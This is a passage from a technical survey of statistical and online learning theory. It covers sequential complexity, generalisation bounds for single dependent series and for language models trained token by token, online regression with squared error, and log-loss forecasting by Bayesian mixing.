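The ordinary dimension follows the first expression until it reaches d, then stops growing. The sequential dimension keeps growing slowly because an opponent can still halve the range of possible values for each weight. For a single weight and α = 10⁻⁶, the ordinary dimension is 1 and the sequential dimension is 20.

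Bullins and colleagues use these dimensions to answer a question, open since 2015, about minimising a convex function g. The algorithm can query n points and learns the value and a slope of g at each. When g changes by at most the Euclidean distance moved and the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1, the best known error was of order 1/√n and the lower bound of order 1/n. They prove that 1/n is achievable in this case up to logarithmic factors, and that n^(−θ) is achievable in general for p < q and n ≤ d.

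Martínez-Rubio and Guzmán (2026) explain in *Stable Movement for Nondual Lipschitz Convex Optimization* that ordinary regret bounds cannot give such a rate. Losses equal to the first weight times a random sign force an average regret of order 1/√n in every one of these balls. But the tangents of a single convex function g can't fluctuate like this, because they all lie below g, so the largest tangent at any point u is at most g(u). Bullins and colleagues therefore compare the learner's average loss with the comparator's *largest* loss over the rounds, and bound this smaller form of regret using the sequential dimension.

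Their argument shows that a good strategy exists, but the algorithm it yields takes exponential time. Martínez-Rubio and Guzmán give a polynomial-time algorithm. It keeps the set of points at which all tangents so far lie below a target level, and queries a point in that set. If g is high there, the new tangent removes the point and everything within a certain distance of it, so the next query must be at least that far away. When the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, a carefully averaged choice of points keeps the total Euclidean movement below a power of a logarithm. If the current gap between the upper and lower bounds on the minimum is Γ, each unsuccessful query forces a move of at least Γ/2. The number of such queries is therefore of order 1/Γ up to logarithms, which gives the 1/n rate.

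## One long dependent series

Daily rainfall, electricity demand and a patient's heart rate each come as a single long series. Nobody can rerun the process to get a second, independent series, so a learner has to judge its predictors on the one it has. Its task is easier than an online learner's in one respect, because it can use the whole series before choosing a predictor.

### The martingale law as a generalisation bound

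For a single function f, the average of the martingale differences Dₜ(f) (conditional expectation minus observed value) tends to zero whatever the process. A class F satisfies the *uniform martingale law of large numbers* if this also holds for the worst f in the class, at a speed that doesn't depend on the process. That is, for every δ > 0,

sup_P P( sup_{n≥m} sup_{f∈F} |(1/n) Σₜ Dₜ(f)| > δ ) → 0 as m → ∞,

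where the outer supremum runs over all joint distributions P of the series. Rakhlin and colleagues proved that a bounded class satisfies the law exactly when R_seq(F) tends to zero, or equivalently when its sequential fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin. Thresholds satisfy the classical law for independent data but not this one.

To read the law as a generalisation bound, apply it to losses. Write rₜ(f) for the conditional risk of f at step t, which is the expected value of ℓ(f, Zₜ) given Z₁,…,Zₜ₋₁. The symmetrisation argument for finite classes covers all predictors at once, so it also covers a predictor f̂ that the learner picks after seeing everything:

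E (1/n) Σₜ rₜ(f̂) ≤ E (1/n) Σₜ ℓ(f̂, Zₜ) + 2 R_seq(ℓ∘F).

For the 1,000 mail filters and 10,000 messages, the last term is at most 0.037. Older laws for dependent data instead compare the whole average with a single expected value.

### Three kinds of risk

Suppose it rains with probability 0.2 after a dry day and 0.6 after a wet one, and a forecaster always predicts a dry day. The table shows six days, starting after a dry one.

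| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Average | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | dry | dry | wet | wet | dry | wet | | not yet known |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | not yet known |
| Conditional risk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.6 |

The *observed loss* is 0.50, the *path risk* (the average conditional risk along the series) is 0.33, and the *next-step risk* is 0.6. The forecaster can compute only the observed loss. As the series grows, the observed loss and the path risk approach each other by the martingale law, and here both tend to 1/3, the long-run share of wet days. The next-step risk doesn't converge, because it is 0.2 after every dry day and 0.6 after every wet one, however long the series gets.

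This affects which predictor is better. Over a long series, "always dry" has a risk of 1/3 and "always wet" has a risk of 2/3, but "always wet" is better on the day after a wet day. A richer rule that repeats yesterday's weather has a lower path risk, about 0.27, yet its next-step risk is still either 0.2 or 0.4, depending on whether yesterday was wet.

### Learning to do well along the path

Dawid and Tewari define learning from a general process in terms of the path risk. A class is *process learnable* if some rule can choose a predictor f̂ from the full series such that

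E [ (1/n) Σₜ rₜ(f̂) − inf_{f∈F} (1/n) Σₜ rₜ(f) ]

tends to zero, uniformly over all processes. They prove that picking the predictor with the lowest observed loss keeps this excess below 4 R_seq(ℓ∘F). The argument uses the martingale law twice, once for f̂ and once for the predictor with the lowest path risk. For the mail filters the excess is at most 0.074.

The same rule can fail in the online game, as it does for the single-point functions, but here the learner doesn't have to commit until the end. If the series is a fixed list of examples with no randomness, each conditional risk equals the observed loss, and the predictor with the fewest errors is the best one by definition. Process learning is hard because the path risk also includes examples that could have arrived but didn't.

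Thresholds cannot be learned in this setting. Dawid and Tewari show that if a class of yes-or-no predictors has infinite Littlestone dimension, then for every n and every learning rule there is a process on which the excess is at least 1/8. A class is therefore process learnable exactly when it is online learnable. The equivalence extends to real-valued predictors under the absolute loss, and to a version in which the learner must choose a predictor before each step.

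The best predictor may depend on how the series turns out. In one of their examples, every outcome is f⋆(Xₜ) plus fresh noise plus a constant error, like that of a miscalibrated instrument, which the process draws once at the start. The error affects every later outcome, so the dependence never fades. Under squared loss, the predictor with the lowest observed loss converges to f⋆ plus the constant error, which forecasts this series better than f⋆ alone. Its path risk converges to the variance of the fresh noise, which is the lowest possible value.

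### From the path to the next step

A forecaster usually cares about tomorrow. To get there, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, give the past steps weights q₁,…,qₙ, which normally add up to 1, and measure how far the weighted past differs from the next step:

disc(q) = sup_{f∈F} [ rₙ₊₁(f) − Σₜ qₜ rₜ(f) ].

This *discrepancy* is zero for independent draws from a fixed distribution. By definition, the next-step risk is at most the weighted path risk plus the discrepancy, and a weighted martingale law then replaces the path risk with observed losses. For losses between 0 and M and any tolerance α, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

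rₙ₊₁(f) ≤ Σₜ qₜ ℓ(f, Zₜ) + disc(q) + 2α + M ‖q‖₂ √(2 ln(E N₁(α) / δ)).

‖q‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It is 1/√n when the weight is spread equally over all n steps and 1/√k when it is spread equally over only k of them, so ignoring part of the past reduces precision.

In the weather example, suppose that the forecaster has 10,000 days of records, the last day was wet, and the class contains only "always dry" and "always wet". With δ = 0.05 and equal weights, the final term is 0.027, but the discrepancy is about 0.27, since "always dry" has risk 0.6 tomorrow and 0.33 on average. The forecaster can instead use only the days that followed a wet day, about 3,333 of them. Their conditional risks equal tomorrow's, so the discrepancy vanishes, while the final term rises only to 0.047. (The formula assumes that the forecaster fixes the weights in advance, and these depend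 on the data. With only two rules, a direct calculation that allows for every possible number of such days gives about the same figure.)

N₁(α) is the sequential covering number of the losses, averaged over random trees generated by the process. At each node, the construction makes two independent draws from the conditional distribution, and a coin flip determines which one becomes part of the history. This average can be much smaller than the covering number of the worst tree, so forecasting a particular process can be much easier than playing against an opponent. Kuznetsov and Mohri consider a series of zeros and ones in which each value repeats the previous one with probability 2/3. Thresholds between 0 and 1 behave in only two ways on such data, so the average covering number is 2. The worst tree of depth n, with inputs anywhere between 0 and 1, needs 2ⁿ covering trees at tolerance zero.

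The paper also gives versions based on R_seq, which are easier to apply to linear predictors but much looser. When the predictor's weights and the inputs have length at most 1 and squared errors are at most 1, the complexity term is about 2,500 at n = 10,000 with equal weights. It is this large mainly because the contraction step for trees introduces powers of ln n.

### When data can reveal the discrepancy

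The discrepancy depends on the next step, which the learner has not observed, so the learner cannot determine it from data alone. Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that the process changes slowly enough for the last s steps to approximate the next one. They split the discrepancy into two parts. The first measures how much the last s steps differ from the weighted past. The learner can estimate it by replacing conditional risks with observed losses, which adds another covering term to the bound. The second measures how much the next step differs from the last s, and the learner has to assume that it is small. If the conditional distribution changes by at most γ per step in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event), the second part is at most (s + 1)Mγ/2.

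A longer window reduces the noise in the estimate but increases the error from drift. For a class of VC dimension d, a window of s examples and a drift of γ per step, the noise is of order √(d/s) and the drift error is of order sγ, ignoring logarithms. The best window length makes both of order (dγ)^{1/3}. Barve and Long proved in 1996 that no learner can do better than this order, even when the examples are independent and only their distribution drifts. With d = 1, a drift of 0.001 per step makes an error of around 0.1 unavoidable.

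Slow change is a reasonable assumption for electricity demand, which grows over years, but not for the weather example, where the conditional distribution jumps whenever the weather changes. The last hundred days include both kinds of day and have an average risk near 1/3, while tomorrow's risk is either 0.2 or 0.6. The weights that removed the discrepancy in that example came from knowing that only yesterday's weather matters. Both cases require an assumption about the process, and the forecaster has to choose one that suits the series.

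The discrepancy also depends on the predictors, so it can be small even when the distributions differ greatly. One example is a random walk around a circle of numbered positions that steps down with probability p and up otherwise, with predictors that add a fixed shift to the current position. Each predictor's error has the same distribution at every position, so the discrepancy is zero for any weights that add up to 1. Comparing the distributions directly would suggest a large difference, because the next position has only two possible values while past positions cover the whole circle.

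Kuznetsov and Mohri turn the bound into a two-stage forecasting method. It first finds the non-negative weights that minimise the estimated discrepancy, then fits a regularised regression to the weighted data.

### Series whose memory fades

Most earlier bounds assume that the process is stationary (shifting the series in time leaves its distribution unchanged) and *mixing* (the fading memory from the opening section). In the weather example, changing today's weather changes the probability of rain ten days later by 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. A standard proof cuts such a series into blocks, drops every other block, and treats the rest as independent. With ten-day blocks, 10,000 days of records provide 500 nearly independent blocks.

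Where these assumptions hold, they allow more than the martingale law does, because a finite classical VC dimension is then enough for a learner to find a good threshold from a single series. However, the target is now the risk under the stationary distribution, which averages over all possible histories. A forecaster who always says "dry" has a stationary risk of 1/3, but after a wet day the risk for tomorrow is different.

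Kuznetsov and Mohri object to relying on mixing, partly because it is hard to verify from data. A Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, is stationary only if it starts in its equilibrium distribution. Models with long memory may mix arbitrarily slowly or not at all, and even some simple autoregressive series don't mix. The mixing condition also doesn't depend on which predictors and loss the forecaster uses, although the walk around the circle shows how much they matter.

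Some results need weaker assumptions. Rakhlin and colleagues cite a theorem of Adams and Nobel that gives uniform convergence for classes of finite VC dimension on any ergodic series, meaning one whose long-run averages settle at fixed values. The theorem is asymptotic, so a forecaster can't use it to work out how long a series needs to be. *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) uses online learning's treatment of dependence to obtain risk bounds for stationary series that resemble those for independent data.

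### Counting what the learner reveals

A bound over a whole class accounts for every predictor the learner might have chosen. In May 2026, Futami and Fujisawa gave a bound that accounts only for what the learner reveals about its data. It uses the pairs of examples described in the opening section, where a fair coin Uₜ decides which of the two the learner receives in round t. If the learner overfits, the updated predictor does better on the example it received than on the other, so the coin's outcome can be inferred from the predictor's losses.

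Let Iₜ be the information, in natural units, that the loss on the first example of the pair carries about Uₜ, given the learner's history and the pair itself. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected difference between the average loss on the unused examples and on the used ones is at most

(2/n) Σₜ √(2Iₜ) ≤ 2 √(2 Σₜ Iₜ / n).

If a learner ignores its data, its output contains no information about the data and the gap is zero. When a condition on the variance holds, the bound is linear in the information instead of depending on its square root, which gives faster rates.

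Sequential covers provide a ceiling on the total information. Fix everything random except the coins. The possible histories then form a binary tree, in which each coin toss picks a branch. Suppose that losses are 0 or 1 and that on every path some member of the loss class reproduces the learner's entire sequence of losses. An exact cover contains a tree with the same sequence, so the number of that tree within the cover determines all the losses. The losses can therefore reveal no more about the coins than this number does, and

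Σₜ Iₜ ≤ ln N(0, ℓ∘F, n) ≤ d ln(en/d),

where d is the Littlestone dimension of the loss class. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this limits the gap to 0.25. The main theorems don't use covers, and the assumption about paths is a strong one, so the inequality mainly explains how the information terms relate to sequential complexity.

The information can be far below any such upper bound. In one example from the paper, the learner estimates a threshold, and each new input is uniform between zero and the current estimate, so past updates determine the range of later inputs. The Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite, and the final estimate carries infinite information about the data. Yet the total of the Iₜ is of order ln n, and the gap is of order (ln n)/n. Futami and Fujisawa also apply the method to learners that choose which labels to request and to bandit problems, where a learner sees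 only the reward of the action it took. Their bounds hold on average, not with high probability, and require bounded losses.

### Language models, one token at a time

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it, so its training text is a very long dependent series. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) avoided the dependence by treating whole documents as independent examples. There are far fewer documents than tokens, and the resulting guarantee was better than random guessing only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

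Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead. Their bound doesn't use sequential complexity. A model stored in a computer file is one of countably many, so it is enough to apply Azuma's inequality, which limits the sum of bounded martingale differences, to each possible model separately. Each model h gets a weight P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data, that shrinks with the compressed size of its file. With probability at least 1 − δ, all models then satisfy

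path risk ≤ observed loss + Δ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where Δ is the range of the loss. This is the finite-class bound again, with ln|F| replaced by roughly 0.69 times the file size in bits. The loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, and mixing in a little uniform guessing keeps it bounded.

The method gives guarantees for models that people use. On a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, with two bits per parameter, the path risk is at most 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B, 4.51 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 6.39 for the 70-billion one, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The largest model predicts the text best but has the worst guarantee because of its file size. The square root in the bound, which is multiplied by a range of well over ten bits, is about 0.06 for 7 billion parameters and 0.20 for 70 billion.

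To test whether such a guarantee could reflect nothing more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for tables of token statistics. The best table, which used one preceding token, had a bound of 10.5 bits on a smaller data set, and longer contexts made the tables too large. A small GPT-2 model with its full context had a bound of 7.6 bits.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) also uses a countable class but replaces Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the losses vary. Let C be the file size in natural units divided by the number of training tokens. Azuma's inequality gives a main term proportional to √C, and the new inequality reduces it to C ln V, where V is the number of different tokens. For a typical model with one parameter per 20 training tokens, three bits per parameter and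 50,000 different tokens, C is about 0.1. The total gap is then about 1.8 natural units per token, or 2.6 bits, on top of a training loss of about 2 units. Random guessing has a loss of about 11 units.

The ratio of parameters to tokens stays fixed as these models grow, so the main term doesn't shrink with size. Finzi and colleagues therefore also estimate the information in a model from its training curve, by adding up how far the loss during training exceeded the final loss. In their experiments, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. It gives a looser bound for the models they tested, which had fewer than 12 billion parameters, but the bound keeps improving as models grow.

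Both bounds limit the path risk, which is the loss if we kept every context in the training text and redrew only the next token. Lotfi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to other contexts. They defend it by pointing out that many different tokens can follow the same context, so a model can't do well on fresh draws by memorising the text. They also estimated the path risk of GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to draw the new tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but it comes from a few models of one family. A bound for new prompts would need something like the discrepancy of Kuznetsov and Mohri, which neither paper estimates.

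In antibody design, the contexts from training can be the ones that matter, because biologists often start from a known antibody and use a model to propose changes at particular positions. The model then predicts new tokens in contexts it has already seen. For a model with 94 million parameters trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtain a guarantee of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

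## Online regression with squared error

Most of the regret bounds so far shrink no faster than 1/√n, because an opponent who tosses coins always gives some predictor a little luck. In regression the learner predicts a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, and often the loss is the squared error (ŷ − y)². The learner can then do much better. With 1,000 predictors, 10,000 rounds and all values between −1 and 1, the general theory bounds the average regret by 0.30. An argument that uses the curvature of the squared error lowers this to 0.0055. (Regret of this kind returns later as a way to bound imitation error.)

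### Why curvature helps

Suppose F contains two predictors, "always −1" and "always 1", and the opponent tosses a fair coin in each of 10,000 rounds to choose the outcome, −1 or 1. The learner always predicts 0. The table shows the expected average losses.

| | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1 | 1 |
| Predictor fixed in advance | 1 | 2 |
| Better predictor in hindsight | 0.992 | 1.984 |
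| Regret | 0.008 | −0.984 |

Choosing the better predictor in hindsight gives only a small advantage under either loss. Under absolute error, a predictor far from the average outcome does no worse on average than one close to it, so this small advantage is the whole regret. Under squared error, a predictor far from the average outcome has a larger average loss, and the learner easily beats both predictors.

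The opponent needs predictors near the middle to force positive regret. If they are −a and a instead, the regret of always predicting 0 is about 0.016a − a². This peaks at only 0.00006, when a = 0.008. In general the maximum is about 2/(πn), so the learner's regret against two constant predictors is now of order 1/n.

The gain depends on predicting a value between the two. A learner who follows one of the predictors at random, as exponential weights did for the mail filters, has an expected loss of 2 per round and a regret of 0.016. Rakhlin and Sridharan note in *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions* (2015) that this random choice effectively makes the loss linear.

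They also point out that R_seq(F) is of order at least 1/√n whenever F contains two distinct functions, so no bound proportional to it can show the faster rate. Sequential Rademacher complexity measures how well functions in F can agree with the random signs, but it includes no penalty for being far from the average outcome.

### The missing charge

Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Nonparametric Regression*, recover the charge from the minimax argument. After the swap in the order of play, the opponent announces the distribution of yₜ, and the learner's best reply under squared error is its mean μₜ. For any f, leaving out the subscripts and writing f for f(xₜ),

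(μ − y)² − (f − y)² = 2(y − μ)(f − μ) − (f − μ)².

The proof for general losses is loose at this step. It replaces the learner's best reply, the mean μ, with f(xₜ). This is valid but discards the term (f(xₜ) − μ)² in every round, which is the amount by which the expected loss of f exceeds that of the mean.

The rest is symmetrisation. Let y′ₜ be a second draw from the distribution of yₜ. Replacing y − μ with y − y′ can only increase the bound, and a random sign εₜ can then multiply the difference. If outcomes lie between −B and B, the difference is at most 2B in absolute value. The expression is convex in the difference, so it is largest at an endpoint, and

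Vₙ(F) ≤ sup_{x,μ} E sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σₜ [4B εₜ (f(xₜ) − μₜ) − (f(xₜ) − μₜ)²].

Here x is a tree of inputs and μ is a tree of numbers between −B and B, both read along the path ε. The right-hand side is the *offset sequential Rademacher complexity* of F. Without the quadratic term, μ would drop out because the signs have mean zero, leaving 4B R_seq(F).

A lower bound of the same form holds. The opponent picks a centre μₜ between −B/2 and B/2 and tosses a coin to choose the outcome μₜ + B/2 or μₜ − B/2. The learner's best prediction is μₜ, and the identity above gives the same expression with B in place of 4B. Offset complexity therefore determines the regret up to these constants.

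### One thousand predictors again

For a finite class, the exponential argument works as before, with one difference. Take a single f and let a = f(xₙ) − μₙ in the last round. Averaging over the last sign gives

E exp(λ(4B εₙ a − a²)) ≤ exp(8λ²B²a² − λa²),

and the right-hand side equals 1 if λ = 1/(8B²), whatever a is. Each round used to contribute a factor of up to e^{λ²/2}. Now the rounds contribute nothing and only the term ln|F|/λ is left, so

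Vₙ(F) ≤ 8B² ln|F| / n.

With 1,000 predictors and B = 1, the total regret is at most 55 for any number of rounds.

Applying the same argument directly to 2(y − μ)(f − μ) − (f − μ)², without random signs, improves the constant from 8 to 2 and the total to 14. An explicit forecaster achieves this. For each extreme outcome y = B and y = −B, it computes

W(y) = Σ_f exp(−[past loss of f + (f(xₜ) − y)²] / (2B²))

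and predicts (B/2) ln(W(B)/W(−B)). Rakhlin and Sridharan derive a forecaster of this form by the relaxation method, but with B² in place of 2B², and they state a total regret of at most B² ln|F|. That constant is too small. In a single round with B = 1 and the predictors −1 and 1, the opponent can force a regret of 1, while ln 2 is only about 0.69.

### Linear predictors

For linear functions of d features, the relaxation method leads to a known algorithm, the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster:

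ŷₜ = xₜᵀ (λI + Σ_{j≤t} xⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_{j<t} yⱼxⱼ.

This is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖² on the weights), except that the matrix also includes the current input xₜ, whose outcome is still unknown. Including xₜ pulls the prediction towards zero, most strongly when xₜ points in a direction with little past data. For example, if the only feature always equals 1 and λ = 1, the prediction is the sum of the t − 1 past outcomes divided by t + 1.

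For inputs of length at most 1, the average regret against weights w is at most

4dB² ln(n/(λd))/n + λ‖w‖²/n,

which is of order d ln n / n. Rakhlin and Sridharan cite a class with covers of size δ^(−d) for which no learner can improve on this order, so the logarithm is sometimes necessary.

The next table compares these bounds with the general one for n = 10,000, B = λ = 1, and weights of length at most 1. The general bound is 2L R_seq(F), where L, the slope of the squared error, can reach 4.

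| Class | General bound | Bound using curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 predictors | 0.30 | 0.0055 |
| Linear, 2 features | 0.08 | 0.0069 |
| Linear, 10 features | 0.08 | 0.028 |
| Linear, 100 features | 0.08 | 0.18 |

In the last row, curvature gives the worse bound, because the general bound does not grow with d.

### Rates for infinite classes

For an infinite class, Rakhlin and Sridharan combine the finite bound with chaining. They cover the class at a coarse tolerance γ and use the quadratic term there, then handle the finer corrections in the usual way. Up to a constant factor, the total regret n Vₙ(F) is at most

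ln N₂(γ, F, n) + ρn + √n ∫_ρ^γ √(ln N₂(δ, F, n)) dδ,

for any ρ < γ. In ordinary chaining the integral runs up to 1. Here it stops at γ, and the coarse cover costs its entropy instead of √n times the square root of its entropy.

The quadratic penalty depends on the size of f − μ, but the finite bound needs a penalty that depends on the size of v, the covering tree that approximates f − μ. Rakhlin and Sridharan therefore add a tree of zeros to the cover. If f − μ has root mean square at most γ along the path, the zero tree is close enough and needs no penalty. Otherwise v is at most twice as large as f − μ, so the squared size of f − μ is at least a quarter of v's.

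Suppose that the sequential entropy grows as δ^(−p). For p < 2, setting γ = n^(−1/(p+2)) balances the entropy of the coarse cover and the integral, and the average regret is of order n^(−2/(p+2)). For p > 2, small scales dominate the integral, and the rate is n^(−1/p) regardless of γ. Lipschitz functions of m features have p = m, so the first rate applies when m = 1 and the second when m ≥ 3.

| Features | Absolute error | Squared error |
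|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) ln n | n^(−1/2) ln n |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/3) |
| 4 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) |

At n = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the two rates in the first row are 0.01 and 0.002. With two or more features, curvature no longer improves the rate, because a very rich class can match the sign of every coin toss by a small margin. With p = 4 and n = 10,000, this margin is about 0.1 per round. The gain from matching the signs is proportional to the margin, but the quadratic penalty is proportional to its square, which is too small to cancel the gain.

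These rates require chaining. Vladimir Vovk earlier applied an aggregating algorithm to a fixed list of functions that contains, for every member of F, a function within δ of it at every input. If the entropy of that list is δ^(−p), his method gives a rate of n^(−1/(p+1)). For p = 1, this is n^(−1/2), which is slower than the n^(−2/3) obtained with chaining.

The regret can be even smaller if the best predictor's total loss, L⋆, is small. For p < 2, Rakhlin and Sridharan bound the total regret by a constant times √(L⋆ ln n) + ln n, assuming the learner knows L⋆ in advance. For p = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this improves on the general rate only if L⋆ is below roughly n^(2/3), which is about 460 when n = 10,000.

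The rates for other losses lie between the two columns of the table, depending on how sharply the loss curves. For |ŷ − y|^q with q ≥ 2, the 2015 paper gives an upper bound of order n^(−q/(2(q−1)+p)) when p < 2, up to logarithmic factors. With p = 1, this is n^(−2/3) for squared error and n^(−4/7) for the fourth power. It approaches n^(−1/2) as q grows, because a high power is nearly flat around zero. Log loss needs a different argument because its slope is unbounded.

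### The same rates as for independent data

These rates also hold for independent examples, with classical entropy replacing sequential entropy and excess test error replacing regret. When the two entropies grow similarly, as they do for Lipschitz functions, letting an opponent choose every input and outcome therefore worsens the rate by at most logarithmic factors. Rakhlin and Sridharan call the agreement striking, since online-to-batch conversion turns any regret bound into a guarantee for independent data, and one might expect a guarantee obtained through the harder online problem to be weaker than one proved directly.

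The agreement fails where the entropies differ. For example, against the bisecting opponent, the minimax regret of thresholds under squared error is 1/4 for every n, and always predicting 1/2 is optimal.

*Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (2013) finds another change at p = 2 for independent data. It compares the agnostic problem with the easier one in which F contains the function that gives the true average outcome for every input. The two problems have the same rate for most classes of interest, but the agnostic rate can be slower when the entropy grows as δ^(−p) with p > 2.

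Offset complexity also works for independent data, with a fixed sample in place of the tree. *Learning with Square Loss* (2015) uses it to bound the excess error of a two-step improper method and also proves a lower bound. The lower bound subtracts a similar complexity for the set from which the learner picks its final predictor, so it is weaker when that set is larger.

### Lower bounds for every class

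Showing that a particular class F cannot be learned faster requires a lower bound on its offset complexity. The natural tool is the sequential fat-shattering dimension, which guarantees functions that are on the correct side of a threshold by at least α/2 at every node. For squared error, it also matters how far the functions can be from the threshold, and the dimension sets no upper limit on that distance.

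Suppose a class has dimension 20 at α = 0.05. Over 10,000 rounds, the opponent can show each of 20 nodes 500 times in a row, with the threshold as the centre μ and outcomes μ + 1 or μ − 1. The signs in a block of 500 add up to about 18 in absolute value. For a function exactly 0.025 from the threshold, the linear term adds 2 × 0.025 × 18 ≈ 0.9 and the squared term subtracts 500 × 0.025² ≈ 0.3, so the opponent gains about 0.6 per block. For a function 0.5 from the threshold, the linear term adds 18 and the squared term subtracts 125. If the class has only functions 0.5 from the threshold, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

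In 2014, Rakhlin and Sridharan avoided this problem by changing the class. They added functions that stay α/2 from the thresholds and showed that the new dimension is at most twice the original plus 4. For p ≤ 2, the resulting lower bound of order n^(−2/(p+2)) holds for some class with the given entropy, but it does not apply to the original class. For p ≥ 2, their bound of order n^(−1/p), up to logarithms, holds for every bounded class because the opponent can use a new node in every round and doesn't need blocks.

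Jia (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Statistical Learning*, a doctoral thesis, removes the restriction for p < 2. The relevant chapter is joint work that first appeared as Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *A Gapped Scale-Sensitive Dimension and Lower Bounds for Offset Rademacher Complexity*. Its *gapped dimension* d(α, β) is the depth of the deepest tree of inputs that meets two conditions:

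- Each node carries a pair of numbers at least α apart, one for plus and one for minus.
- For every path there is an f in F that comes within β of the number chosen by the sign at every node.

A function must now be close to a specified value, so it can't stray far beyond it and run up an unexpected charge.

The stricter requirement can make the dimension much smaller. At α = 0.001, the constant functions with values between −1 and 1 have sequential fat-shattering dimension 10, like the single weight in the section on linear predictors. Their gapped dimension with β = α/20 is only 1, because the first sign fixes the value to within β, and any two remaining functions then differ by at most 2β = α/10.

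The gapped dimension would be of little use if it were often this much smaller, but the difference is never more than logarithmic. Jia and colleagues prove that

ln N_∞(α + β, F, n) ≤ d(α, β) ln(2en/β),

so a class with large sequential entropy must also have a large gapped dimension. From this they deduce that *every* class of functions between −1 and 1 whose sequential entropy is at least of order α^(−p) has minimax regret of order at least n^(−2/(p+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For p < 2 this matches the upper bound.

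The same lower bound, with classical entropy, holds for a learner who sees all the inputs in advance. Knowing the inputs therefore cannot improve the rate n^(−2/3) for one-feature Lipschitz functions by more than logarithmic factors, whereas for thresholds it determines whether learning is possible at all.

The upper and lower bounds in the thesis differ in their logarithmic factors. For finite and d-dimensional classes, where p = 0, the theorem guarantees only a total regret of constant order, up to logarithms, so it does not establish ln|F| or d ln n for a particular class.

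A more awkward gap is that the lower bound lets outcomes and predictions lie between −2 and 2, although the functions in F stay between −1 and 1. The opponent needs the wider range to place outcomes 1 above or below any centre. If outcomes must stay between −1 and 1, the upper bound still applies, but the lower bound does not. Jia notes that the 2014 lower bound has the same defect and knows of no general technique that avoids it.

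## Probability forecasts with log loss

Training a language model reduces its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that occurred. A weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it stays dry. At a probability of 0.999, the loss on a dry day is 6.9, and at a probability of 1 it is infinite.

Because probabilities multiply, a model's log losses over a text add up to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole text. Dividing this total by ln 2 gives roughly the number of bits needed to store the text using the model. Similarly, a policy's total log loss on an expert's recorded actions shows how probable those actions are under the policy, which is why a later section on imitation uses this loss.

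The bounds for absolute and squared error don't apply to log loss, because they need a loss with a bounded slope or bounded outcomes. But for a finite class, log loss is easier to handle than absolute or squared error.

### Mixing the forecasters

The forecaster f gives outcome y probability fₜ(y) in round t, and gives the whole sequence probability P_f = f₁(y₁)⋯fₙ(yₙ). *Bayesian mixing* is the exponential weights algorithm with η = 1, except that the learner forecasts the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities instead of following one forecaster at random. Under log loss, each update multiplies a forecaster's weight by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

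Suppose forecaster A always gives rain a probability of 0.8 and forecaster B always gives it 0.3. The table shows the mixture over two rainy days and a dry one.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Product | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | rain | dry | | |
| A's probability for it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.128 | 2.06 |
| B's probability for it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.063 | 2.76 |
| Weight on A that morning | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | | |
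| Mixture's probability for it | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.0955 | 2.35 |

The mixture's product is exactly the average of 0.128 and 0.063. This always happens, because the rescaling factors cancel from one round to the next. If qₜ is the learner's forecast, then

q₁(y₁)⋯qₙ(yₙ) = (1/|F|) Σ_f P_f ≥ (1/|F|) max_f P_f.

Taking negative logarithms, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most ln|F|, so

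Vₙ(F) ≤ ln|F| / n.

In the example, the total regret is 0.29 and the upper bound is ln 2, or about 0.69. With 1,000 forecasters, the bound is about 6.9 over any number of rounds. The argument holds for every sequence, without taking expectations, and for any number of possible outcomes. No learner can improve on this bound for all classes. If 1,024 forecasters each predict a different sequence of ten coin tosses with certainty, any learner gives at least one of those sequences a probability of 1/1,024 or less, so its total regret on that sequence is at least ln 1,024.

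The finite bound is also useful for infinite classes that a finite list can approximate. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) uses such a list to compete with the best monotone density. The logarithm of the list's size and the total regret are both of order √(n ln n).

### Why chaining fails

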